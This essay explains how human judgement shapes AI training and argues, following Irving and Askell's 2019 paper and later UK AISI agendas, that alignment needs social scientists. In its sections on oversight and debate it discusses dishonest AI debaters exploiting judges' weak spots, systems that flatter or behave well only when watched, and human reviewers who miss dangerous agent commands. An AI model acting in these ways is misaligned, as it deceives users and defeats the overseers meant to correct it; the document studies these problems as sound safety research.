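# Social scientists in AI alignment research: the argument, the experiments and the objections

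## How human judgement enters the training of AI systems

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. It concerns what a system aims at more than what it can do. A chatbot that could work out the right answer but gives a flattering one instead is capable but misaligned. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, their survey of the field, speak of systems that behave "in line with human intentions and values". Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), used much the same broad definition in an October 2025 keynote, recorded in *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*.

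Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) starts from the premise that human values, meaning a person's full set of detailed preferences, are too complex to write down as a list of simple rules. But people can often say which of two particular outcomes is better, so developers collect many such judgements and train AI systems on them. Any flaws in the judgements then affect the system too, which is the basis of the case for bringing in researchers who study people.

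### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives in the style of those documents. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still rely heavily on RLHF for alignment and disclose little about how they use it.

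*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, uses an example that can illustrate the whole process. Someone tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking.

Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a message instead of continuing it. The model then produces two replies to the panicking speaker. One bluntly tells the speaker that they'll be fine and should practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run, and advises picking the one or two points the audience should remember. A rater (a person who scores or compares AI outputs) reads both and marks a preference, commonly on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some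 early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. For training, developers often reduce the mark to which reply the rater preferred.

Raters compare replies rather than write example answers themselves, mostly because choosing is far easier than composing. Many people can tell which of two replies would calm them down without being able to write the better one. But a comparison only shows which reply is better than the other. Both may be wrong, and the less wrong one still goes into the data as the better reply.

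Most raters for the most popular models are professionals, whom AI companies hire through specialist data firms. These firms work from long written instructions that cover many corner cases. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Companies also gather choices from ordinary users, for instance by showing them two chatbot replies side by side and asking which is better.

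No company could pay people to read every reply a model produces during training, so developers use a reward model, which learns to predict human preferences. They usually make one by training a copy of the language model on the collected comparisons until it gives higher scores to the replies that raters chose. The reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen. If raters consistently favoured the gentler answer to the panicking speaker, it will probably also favour a gentle answer to someone dreading a job interview.

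In the last step, the developers give the language model a large set of prompts, have it write several replies to each, and score the replies with the reward model. Reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error training methods, then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. People need not read any of these replies. The training target is a prediction of what raters would choose, which may differ from what would help the user because the raters may misjudge the replies and the reward model may mispredict the raters. If raters tend to pick the warmer reply even when its advice is worse, the reward model will learn to score warmer replies higher, and training will make the language model's replies warmer. Researchers have found several biases of this kind in real rating data, including a preference for long answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026),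 which explains the method to lawyers, describes the people who make the comparisons as having enormous power over how the AI behaves. That seems right, though they hold this power collectively and mostly without seeing the results.

One popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so it depends on raters just as much. A bigger departure is training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. These tasks don't need a rater's judgement, and Lambert places much of the recent innovation here. Human preferences are still needed for everything without such a check, including advice, explanation, tone and nearly all questions about values.

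### Where else people judge AI

Developers can also use AI feedback, in which an AI model, often one following written principles, makes the training judgements in place of a person. The approach began with Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. A model receives two replies and a principle, such as that an answer should not encourage violence, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. Training then proceeds as in RLHF. AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a reward model can learn from them.

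Somebody still has to write the principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants and explains why. Claude models use it to produce training conversations and to rank possible responses, and both can be used to train later versions. The company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the draft, and expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. A person who drafts one sentence of such a document may well affect more comparisons than any rater could make in a lifetime. But drafting requires a different kind of judgement from rating, because the drafter has to foresee how a model will apply a general sentence to cases that nobody has listed.

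Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage, from curating data to supervising finished systems. Early on, people decide which examples a model should learn from, write many of the prompts, and establish the correct answers for the tests that developers use to compare models. Later, auditors look for signs that a system has done something it should not. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, expects automated filters to do the first sifting and people to confirm any costly step that follows. Auditing is hard for people because nearly everything they review is fine, the rare failure is easy to miss, and the code may be unfamiliar.

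Users also exercise judgement when they supervise AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands on a computer. Many agents ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Since most requests are harmless, that figure doesn't show how well users spot dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. They caught the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

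These results call for caution because the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces human approval. Real developers may be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss for these reasons, although paid testers might get bored faster than people working on something they care about.

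People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the same tool let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from checking everything to watching and stepping in. These figures cannot show whether they step in at the right moments.

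### When the judge knows less than the system

All of this assumes that people can tell good work from bad. They probably can in the case of the panicking speaker. UK AISI describes a harder case, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading it whether it will run or what it will do. Running the code helps if there is a good test. But judging whether a doctor committed malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and Irving and Askell point out that some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

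Human judgement becomes less reliable as AI systems improve, because people give them harder and more consequential tasks and their wrong answers become more plausible. This can happen without any intention to deceive. A system that has learned only from human verdicts may, as Irving and Askell put it, have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best". If a persuasive mistake and a correct answer earn the same score, training does not favour the correct answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry most about what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. Systematic error is worse than random error here, because asking more raters averages out their random slips but only confirms a mistake they all share.

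Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. (*Human-AI complementarity* uses the term "amplified oversight".) These methods turn a hard judgement into easier ones that people can be trusted to make, usually with AI help. In the simplest version, the rater gets an AI assistant, which might point out a suspicious line of code or look up a fact. But the rater then has to judge the assistant as well, and may ignore good help or follow bad help uncritically.

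### Debate, consultancy and iterated amplification

Irving and Askell chose to examine debate in depth. Two AI debaters receive a question and argue for different answers. They take turns and may say anything, including reasons, rebuttals and warnings that the judge is about to fall for a familiar bias. A human judge reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins. Since one debater wins only if the other loses, developers can train the pair by having them play against each other repeatedly, much as they train systems to play Go. The hope is that the best strategy is to give true and useful answers. This hypothesis is about people as much as machines, because the best strategy is the one that most convinces the human judge.

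In the paper's example, you ask two debaters where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. You know your own tastes but not much about either place. If you could already choose with confidence, the debate could stop there. Otherwise, the Alaska debater raises a hidden flaw in going to Bali, which is that your passport won't arrive in time. This seems to decide it for Alaska, but the Bali debater replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer to this, so Bali wins.

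You only had to follow the passport problem and its solution once the debaters raised them, not think of them yourself. You also didn't have to hear every possible argument. The Alaska debater might have said that Bali is too hot, and the Bali debater might have replied that you prefer too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater might then have brought up the pleasant Alaskan summer, and lost when the Bali debater pointed out that it is January. A skilled debater foresees which arguments will fail and makes the most promising one, so if even the passport argument loses, that is evidence that the others would have lost too. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, since a weak Alaska debater may lose by missing an argument that a stronger one would have found. It also depends on the judge, who could be won over by a bad argument and ignore the rebuttal.

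To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a condition without one, called consultancy. A single adviser, who may have been assigned the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge. If the holiday question had only an adviser for Alaska, that adviser would raise the passport objection, nobody would have a reason to mention the expedited service, and the judge would book the wrong trip.

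In iterated amplification, the scheme from which Irving and Askell derive debate, people break a hard question into easier ones. Developers then train a model to give answers consistent with that breakdown.

### Who the social scientists are

Writers on AI alignment use the term "social scientist" loosely. Irving and Askell mean experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as related fields. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues invite a wider range of researchers, including developmental psychologists, specialists in judgement and decision-making, linguists, anthropologists and philosophers.

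The skill needed is narrower than the list suggests. Irving and Askell want people who know how humans think and behave and who can design rigorous experiments on them. A background in machine learning is not required. Anthropic's study of permission requests illustrates this skill. Someone had to notice that the 97% approval rate could reflect either carelessness or a run of safe commands, plant a command with a known right response, and keep the testers from learning what the study was measuring.

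## The 2019 argument that alignment needs social scientists

Irving and Askell were at the AI company OpenAI when they published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019. Irving had trained in computer science and Askell in philosophy. They admitted they didn't know enough outside machine learning to spell out all the experiments they wanted, and wrote the paper partly to find collaborators who did. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research organisation he cofounded, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Seven years after the paper, he was still making much the same case, with Voudouris and colleagues.

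The two did not number their premises, but the argument comes down to five:

1. Human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers have to teach them to AI systems by asking people about particular cases.
2. People often answer such questions badly.
3. How badly they answer depends on how someone asks.
4. Only experiments on people can show which ways of asking get good answers.
5. A training in machine learning does not teach anyone to run such experiments.

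If all of these hold, alignment research needs people who can run experiments with human participants, and most of them will have to come from the social sciences.

### How well the premises hold up

Human values are hard to write down as rules. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of the principle "do not harm someone needlessly". Knocking someone over while shaking their hand is needless harm, but pushing them to the ground because a car is about to hit them is not. Nearly everyone judges these two cases the same way, but hardly anyone could write a rule that gets them and every other case right. Applying a rule also depends on getting the facts right. A system can't follow a rule that mentions gender unless it can recognise gender, and Irving and Askell cite a finding that commercial gender classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time.

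That doesn't mean developers have to question people, though. Irving and Askell expected books and websites to supply facts about the world and people's answers to supply the values. Language models have since learned a good deal about values from text alone, and developers also train them on written principles. "Avoid needless harm" seems to work tolerably well as an instruction to a model whose training data contain many uses of the word "needless". So of the five premises, this one has probably been weakened the most since 2019, although people still have to check whether a model applies a principle as they meant it.

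Irving and Askell give four reasons why people answer badly. People have biases, including ethical ones such as favouring their own group, and a direct question tends to get a fast, intuitive reply. They lack knowledge, as in the malpractice case. Their capacity is limited, so even someone with every relevant fact couldn't work out the best possible transit system in their head. And some answers are correct only locally. In a trust game, for example, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half. You could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. The answer might differ in another community. Cleverer or better-informed people wouldn't solve this last problem, because it depends on which question is asked and which community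 is asked it.

The argument depends mostly on its claims about how questions are asked. If every way of asking produced the same errors, social scientists could document the errors but not reduce them. Irving and Askell gave two examples when they announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* on OpenAI's website. People's judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the word "morally" appears in the question, and people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex. A developer needs to know which wording gets the better answer, but these examples show only that wording changes answers.

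The word "only" in the fourth premise is open to challenge, because researchers could also reason from theory, or train real AI systems and see what happens. One commenter on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a forum thread about the paper, wanted more argument that testing with real AI systems is safe to do and safe to rely on. If it isn't, they reasoned, theory would have to narrow the options much further than these experiments could. That's a reasonable worry about the order of work, but experiments are still needed, because a theory of debate has to assume something about how human judges behave, and someone has to check that assumption on human judges.

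Of the five claims, the one about machine-learning training depends most on circumstances, since a computer scientist can learn to run experiments or hire someone who knows how. It also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In the forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a computational cognitive scientist complains that people read the title as a call for social scientists of every kind and level. The scientist took Irving and Askell to want a few researchers with doctorates who had run large experiments, could program and could work with machine-learning teams, and said such jobs were rare.

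A social scientist in the thread *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* similarly complained that the agenda was really cognitive science. Anthropologists and sociologists mostly reject the idea of one human core of ethics, and an average across cultures might not describe any actual culture. Irving and Askell deliberately left out groups, arguing that aligning a system with one person is already hard. That's a fair way to limit a paper, but it means they make a much better case for experimental psychologists than for anthropologists.

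### What would count as a good answer

Irving and Askell use "reflective equilibrium" as their standard for a good answer. This is the answer a person would give if someone pointed out their biases in a way that helped avoid them, gave them all the knowledge in the world, and let them think for as long as they liked.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term slightly differently. In his method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, you start from your considered judgements and look for general principles that would explain them. When a principle clashes with a judgement, you revise one or the other until they agree. In the narrow version, your starting judgements barely change. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology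 and economics, and your views may change a great deal. Irving and Askell keep the idea of a person's own view after reflection, but they want an answer to a question and don't require principles.

They also inherit the possibility, which Rawls accepted, that even one person has no unique reflective equilibrium, because the course of the reflection can affect where it ends. Reflection may also fail to remove irrelevant influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which the order and framing of questions swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method answer that a person who knows about such effects can allow for them. But if the answer you would give after endless thought depends on which argument you heard first, you have several such answers, and a developer would have to pick one.

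Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, raises a deeper doubt. He was writing about economists such as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who call decisions bad when people would have decided otherwise with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their standard is very close to Irving and Askell's target. Sugden thinks it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell", and that psychologists have found no sign of such an agent.

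His example is choosing a snack to be delivered in a week. People are more likely to pick something filling and unhealthy if they are hungry when they choose, even though today's hunger has no bearing on how hungry they will be next week. A Mars bar gives more energy and may taste better, while an apple is healthier and more refreshing. Hunger draws attention to the Mars bar's advantages, so hungry people tend to choose it. To correct this apparent mistake and recover the "true" preference, you would have to decide how much attention each quality deserves, and no amount is neutral. Giving every quality equal attention doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how you count them, such as whether health and slimness are one quality or two. Defining the right amount of attention as whatever produces the true preference would be circular.

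Beck (2022) reports in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that some scholars find the idea of correcting people's preferences familiar and others find it incoherent. He thinks that separating two notions of rationality would help settle the disagreement.

Sugden's doubt matters for alignment when the question is one of value. It doesn't affect questions of fact, such as whether a passport will arrive in time, because those have right answers however the judge reasons. Irving and Askell quote Sugden's phrase themselves and concede that reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to real people. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving called reflective equilibrium a limit to aim at that no one would reach, and then gave a more modest example. Researchers had answered job advertisements with résumés that were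 identical except for the applicant's name, and employers called back significantly more often when the name sounded white. A debater could tell an employer to ignore the name and look at the applicant's education.

Most employers would presumably accept that correction. If an employer sees both verdicts and prefers the corrected one, we can call the result an improvement without a theory of the rational self. I think this more modest standard survives Sugden's argument wherever people agree about which influence is the distortion. It fails in cases like the Mars bar, where they may not agree.

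When a system detects an unresolved disagreement, Irving and Askell say it can fall back on an action that is acceptable either way, or wait while people deliberate further. They grant that waiting is sometimes impossible, as when a car's brakes fail and it has to swerve left or right, but they think doing nothing is usually safe. This fallback suits a system that answers questions much better than it suits an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour on someone's behalf. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he hoped people would first use very capable AI for slow, deliberate tasks such as answering questions.

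### The threshold idea

Debate is supposed to move a judge's verdicts towards what the judge would think on reflection, but the result depends on how the judge feels about their own biases. Suppose the judge is an employer who is biased but dislikes being biased. A debater who points out the bias wins the round, so training produces debaters who point out biases, and the employer's verdicts become better than their first reactions. If the employer instead enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, the debater who confirms it wins, and training produces debaters who are increasingly good at confirming it.

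Irving and Askell infer that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. In her talk, Askell described this threshold as a level of "rationality and goodness". A judge needs rationality to see that a correction is right and goodness to want to be corrected.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention in connection with teams of judges, is a simpler case that shows why a threshold is plausible. It concerns majority votes among people who judge independently, and the threshold is exactly 50% accuracy for each person. If each of 101 people is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

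They offer no such theorem for debate, and they call the threshold only an intuition. There might be a wide middle region instead of a sharp line, or the line might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. If there is a threshold, they do not claim to know which side of it people are on.

The possibility that the threshold varies by question seems more serious, because a debater trained to win is rewarded for finding the judge's weak spots. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that optimisation pressure on AI agents that do alignment research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge with a high average score could therefore still be bad at judging the arguments that a trained debater would choose.

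UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* replaces the threshold with an assumption that is easier to state exactly. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In the proposed form of debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers that the debate relies on, but for no more than a fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives that many errors, wherever they fall. Whether people are good enough then depends on how large ε is.

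But how often people are wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about one in a hundred of the questions they ordinarily meet, and debaters could still steer towards strange questions, almost all of which fall within that one per cent. Measuring ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. A reply to the UK AISI post suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. It also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little, though it concedes that this "isn't amazing".

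In 2019, Irving also worried about the assumption that judging a debate is easier than debating. Developers would train a reward model to predict the human judge's verdicts. If that model had to reach human level as a judge before anyone could train the debaters, developers would have to align the judge first, which is the problem they started with. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that this was unresolved, but he hoped that checking whether one statement fits with the last is easier than carrying out a long chain of reasoning.

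### Superjudges

Even if most people fall below the threshold, some may not. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who forecast world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice and teamwork. Among forecasters in general, a short training in probability still had a measurable effect one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

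The analogy with Tetlock's forecasters is encouraging, but it has two weak points. Tetlock could score everyone by checking whether their forecasts came true. Debate is for questions that can't be checked this way, because if developers had the answers, they could train on them directly. Irving and Askell's solution is to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and Askell wanted to finish assessing the judges before AI training began. They give less attention to the second weak point, which is that a dishonest debater is trying to fool the judge, whereas nobody arranges world events to fool a particular forecaster. Good forecasters might be hard to fool, but their forecasting records don't measure this.

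### People in place of machines

In 2019 no AI system could hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experiment would then involve no machine learning. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the part of a computer program, except that their participants would know the debaters were people.

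A debate experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. If experimenters picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because nobody had practised lying. They would therefore have to train the debaters, let them compete against one another and keep the ones who win most. Even then, they could never be sure that a more effective lie didn't exist.

Choosing the task is the hard part. The experimenters must know the true answer so that they can score the judge. There must also be a plausible false answer, or the honest debater could win just because the alternative is unconvincing. The debaters must know more than the judge, who could otherwise answer the question without them. The judge must be able to check some facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't, debate can't help. The full argument must be too long to fit into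 the debate, so that the debaters have to find the point that decides it. The task must not reward spotting human "tells", such as a hesitation before a lie, because an AI wouldn't have them. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically meaningful results. Irving and Askell would also like tasks that touch known biases and resemble real problems in science or ethics, but they don't require this.

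No single task is likely to meet all these requirements. A question with a known answer and a tempting false one has to be neither too easy nor too hard. Debaters who know far more than the judge are scarce and expensive, which keeps experiments small, and an expert in a subject may not be good at lying about it. There is often no agreed answer to the ethical questions where bias matters most. Bias in choices between simple gambles has been studied extensively, but one debater might settle the question with a short calculation. The résumé experiment has a partly agreed answer, since most people think the name shouldn't matter, but the original employers didn't know they were in a study and judges in a debate would. The trial debates that Irving and Askell ran met only some of the requirements. Irving and Askell propose running many different experiments, which takes longer and could miss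 interactions between the requirements.

They list seven questions for social scientists:

1. How well do people judge with no selection or training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, for example by comparing their verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training make people better judges? Candidates include practice, tournaments, peer review and argument mapping (drawing out how the parts of an argument support one another).
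5. Which kinds of question, and which phrasings, do people answer well?
6. Would restrictions on the debaters help? Calm, factual statements may be easier to judge than emotional ones, or it may be the other way round.
7. How should several people combine their judgements: by voting, by discussion, or by something more structured?

The most important question for the plan is whether skill at judging debates transfers from one field to another. Researchers can measure that skill only on questions they know the answers to, but they want to rely on it for questions they can't answer themselves. If a judge who is excellent on physics is mediocre on law, a high score on test questions is weak evidence of how well the judge will do on the questions debate is meant for. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but they hope that the ability to evaluate an argument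 transfers better.

### Reasons for hope and for worry

Much of Irving and Askell's optimism comes from a difference between science and engineering. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in ordinary life, so an artificial laboratory counts against their results. Alignment researchers want the best answers they can get from people, so they can change the conditions, train the judges and drop those who still do badly. This seems right, though filtering the judges can itself introduce bias, as Irving and Askell briefly acknowledge. On questions of value, whoever selects the judges is also partly choosing the values.

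If experiments show that people judge a certain topic badly, researchers can also give up on questions about it, and developers can train the system not to claim to know the answers. That could be a serious loss, because people may most want an AI's help with the questions they judge worst.

Relative results might also be enough. An experiment with human debaters may not predict how accurate judges will be with future AI debaters, but it may show that one debate format works better than another, and that ranking may still hold for AI debaters even if the accuracy figures change. A commenter on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* was sceptical, because AI systems will have a different mix of abilities from people and so a different format may suit them. Irving and Askell had come across an example in one of their own trial games, where the judge could expose a human liar by demanding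 as many details as possible within fifteen seconds. That trick would probably not work on a fluent AI.

They expected negative results to be useful too, and in one way more trustworthy than positive ones. If alignment gets harder as AI improves, a method that fails with human debaters will probably fail with stronger ones, and learning this early leaves time to try another method or to slow dangerous development through policy. But human debaters can be bad at honest explanation as well as at lying. In another of the trials, a layperson picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater hadn't noticed. A stronger honest debater might have noticed it, so such a failure may be due to the debaters rather than the method.

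Irving and Askell worried most about the opposite mistake, an experiment that suggests a method works when it doesn't. The most likely cause is that the dishonest debaters lie badly. Most experts, with possible exceptions in law, politics and philosophy, have spent their careers trying to tell the truth, and they may lack both the skill and the inclination to lie well. If honest debaters win for that reason, the result isn't evidence that the method would work with an AI that lies fluently. Training better liars would help, but the experimenters might have to retrain them or find new ones whenever the task changed.

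Even if the human debaters were excellent liars, the results would have to carry over to AI systems that nobody has built yet. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls this "a hard ask" and does not claim to have solved it. Its partial answer is that people will stay the same as algorithms change, so what researchers learn about judges should outlast any particular method.

### The estimate of scale

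Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people, and millions to tens of millions of short interactions such as answering a question or judging a debate. They did not calculate these figures. Askell estimated the number of interactions by comparing it with the training of other AI systems of the time. Simple image classifiers were trained on thousands of pictures, AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games of Go against itself, and OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 every day.

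At a minute each, ten million judgements would take about 167,000 hours, or a little over eighty people working full time for a year. But the judges in one of Irving and Askell's trial debates had instructions to spend up to fifteen or twenty minutes. At fifteen minutes each, the work would take about 1,250 people working full time for a year.

Learning people's reasons could reduce the number needed, which was part of the appeal of debate. Once a system has learned that people want only so much food at one meal, nobody has to ask people whether they would prefer an omelette or a thousand hot dogs. When asked how she would keep trolls out of such a large pool of judges, Askell said she would use a vetted and trained group rather than the internet at large, because extra judgements from a biased or dishonest person may not help at all. How large that group could grow would depend on how well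 ordinary people judge and how much training improves their judgement.

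## The research programmes proposed since, and who has joined them

Irving and Askell wanted collaborators who knew how to run experiments on people, and by 2026 some such researchers were writing research programmes themselves. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, is the first author of *AI alignment is a human problem*, with Irving among his co-authors. Voudouris and colleagues point out that people routinely delegate work without checking most of it, and that social norms and institutions make this tolerably safe. An electrician who wires a house badly, for example, can lose customers, lose their licence or be sued. AI agents face no such constraints, so more depends on the people who train and supervise them. The programme concentrates on five bottlenecks in that supervision.

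### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Biased and context-sensitive judgement is the most familiar of the five. In a related workshop proposal, Voudouris and colleagues list several well-known distortions and say that they also affect ratings of AI replies. An option that nobody would choose can still change which of the others people prefer. If a rater is torn between a thorough reply and a brief one, a third reply that is as long as the thorough one but has an obvious error may tip the rater towards the thorough one, which now looks good by comparison. People's estimates also drift towards a number they have just seen. People often stop searching once they have found something good enough, so a rater may never reach a mistake in the last paragraph. It is unclear how large these effects are in practice, because researchers have rarely studied them in judgements of open-ended text.

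People can disagree about values without anyone being mistaken. If you ask a hundred people whether a chatbot should encourage someone to move an ailing parent into a care home, much of their disagreement will come from different views of what children owe their parents. Using more careful raters wouldn't remove that disagreement. A reward model trained on all hundred people's answers might learn the majority's view, or a compromise that few of them hold.

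Reviewers' limited attention and throughput are partly a problem of volume. If a company runs a thousand coding agents and each finishes one change an hour, a reviewer who needs ten minutes per change can check six an hour, so checking everything would take about 167 reviewers. Two reviewers could check a random one per cent, but they would miss about 99 out of every 100 harmful changes.

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old files to free space, and nobody ever misses them. To judge that decision, a reviewer has to imagine the cases in which somebody did need the files, and ask whether the agent had any way of knowing. A reviewer who looks only at the harmless outcome may reward a reckless habit. Perhaps the hardest counterfactual question is how a system would behave if nobody were watching,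 because a system that can detect when people are watching may behave well only then.

Finally, people can verify only what they have the expertise to judge. Debate and amplification should help by splitting a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that current methods of this kind assume a single person can judge each part correctly. They give an example from alignment research, in which researchers experiment on a model that they have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. Experts might well disagree on how much the result reveals about whether a new agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues hidden aims of its own, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting the question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.

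Irving and Askell had already listed bias and missing knowledge among the reasons people answer badly. Contested values are a bigger departure, because their 2019 paper did not cover groups. The concern with throughput reflects how much more work AI systems now do.

### The Alignment Project's agenda

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. In the part of its agenda written for cognitive scientists, UK AISI describes the main problem as training an AI model to produce good outputs using the judgements of raters who know less about the task than the model does. The raters may have AI assistants, but those also know less than the model. The outputs can be text, code or actions, and somebody could in theory find out how good each one is.

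UK AISI calls this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people's own behaviour leads to a good result. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, for instance, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders then do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, so the seller doesn't have to make anyone more honest. UK AISI similarly takes the raters' limitations as given and looks for better ways to collect and combine what they say. The analogy is a little loose, because bidders are self-interested, whereas raters are mostly just mistaken, and training rewards the model for winning their approval. UK AISI suggests representative democracy as another example, presumably because voters choose people who know more about government than they do.

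One proposal is to give more weight to confident judgements. Suppose two raters prefer reply A and are each 55% sure, while a third prefers reply B and is 95% sure. A majority vote picks A. But if the three judged independently, their confidence is accurate and each reply was equally likely to be better beforehand, B has about a 93% chance of being the better reply. If the third rater is instead right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, the two replies are almost equally likely to be better. Weighting by confidence therefore works only if developers know whose confidence is reliable. UK AISI also proposes giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

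Two more ideas are to pool several raters' answers and to let raters talk before they answer. Pooling relies on the raters making independent mistakes. Discussion can correct a mistake that one rater notices, but it can also spread the most persuasive rater's mistake to everyone else, which would make pooling less useful. Having several small groups talk separately, and then pooling the groups' answers, might keep some of both benefits.

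Giving raters more time for each comparison means they make fewer of them. In a hundred hours, a rater can make 3,000 comparisons at two minutes each, or 600 at ten minutes each. According to UK AISI, the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, presumably because extra time changes little in either case. Its list of questions includes whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

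Laypeople can often tell which experts to trust from their tone, confidence and crispness. UK AISI also asks whether AI models give similar signs. I'd expect any such sign to become unreliable if developers relied on it, since training would reward the model for imitating it. Signs found by examining the model's internal workings, which UK AISI also mentions, might stay reliable for longer.

The agenda also includes Irving and Askell's idea of having people act out oversight methods that AI models can't yet carry out. One candidate is prover-estimator debate, a newer version of debate meant to deal with dishonest debaters who hide a flaw inside a complicated argument. It had a mathematical theory but hadn't been tested experimentally. UK AISI also wanted to know whether small changes in the input can flip a method's result, and knew of no earlier work on this. Other trials would involve human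 auditors, and some of these would test ways for auditors to review suspicious actions in work that contains information they aren't allowed to see.

The main problem leaves out contested values because it assumes that every output has a knowable quality. This makes experiments much easier to score, but researchers who study how moral codes differ between communities would find little to work on.

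### The 2026 workshop

The workshop that Voudouris and colleagues proposed for the 48th annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, in 2026, does take in values. Their proposal has four questions:

1. What should AI systems align with, given that people's values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time?
2. How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones?
3. How does interacting with AI systems change people's values, and what should alignment researchers do about it?
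4. What do human feedback signals actually measure?

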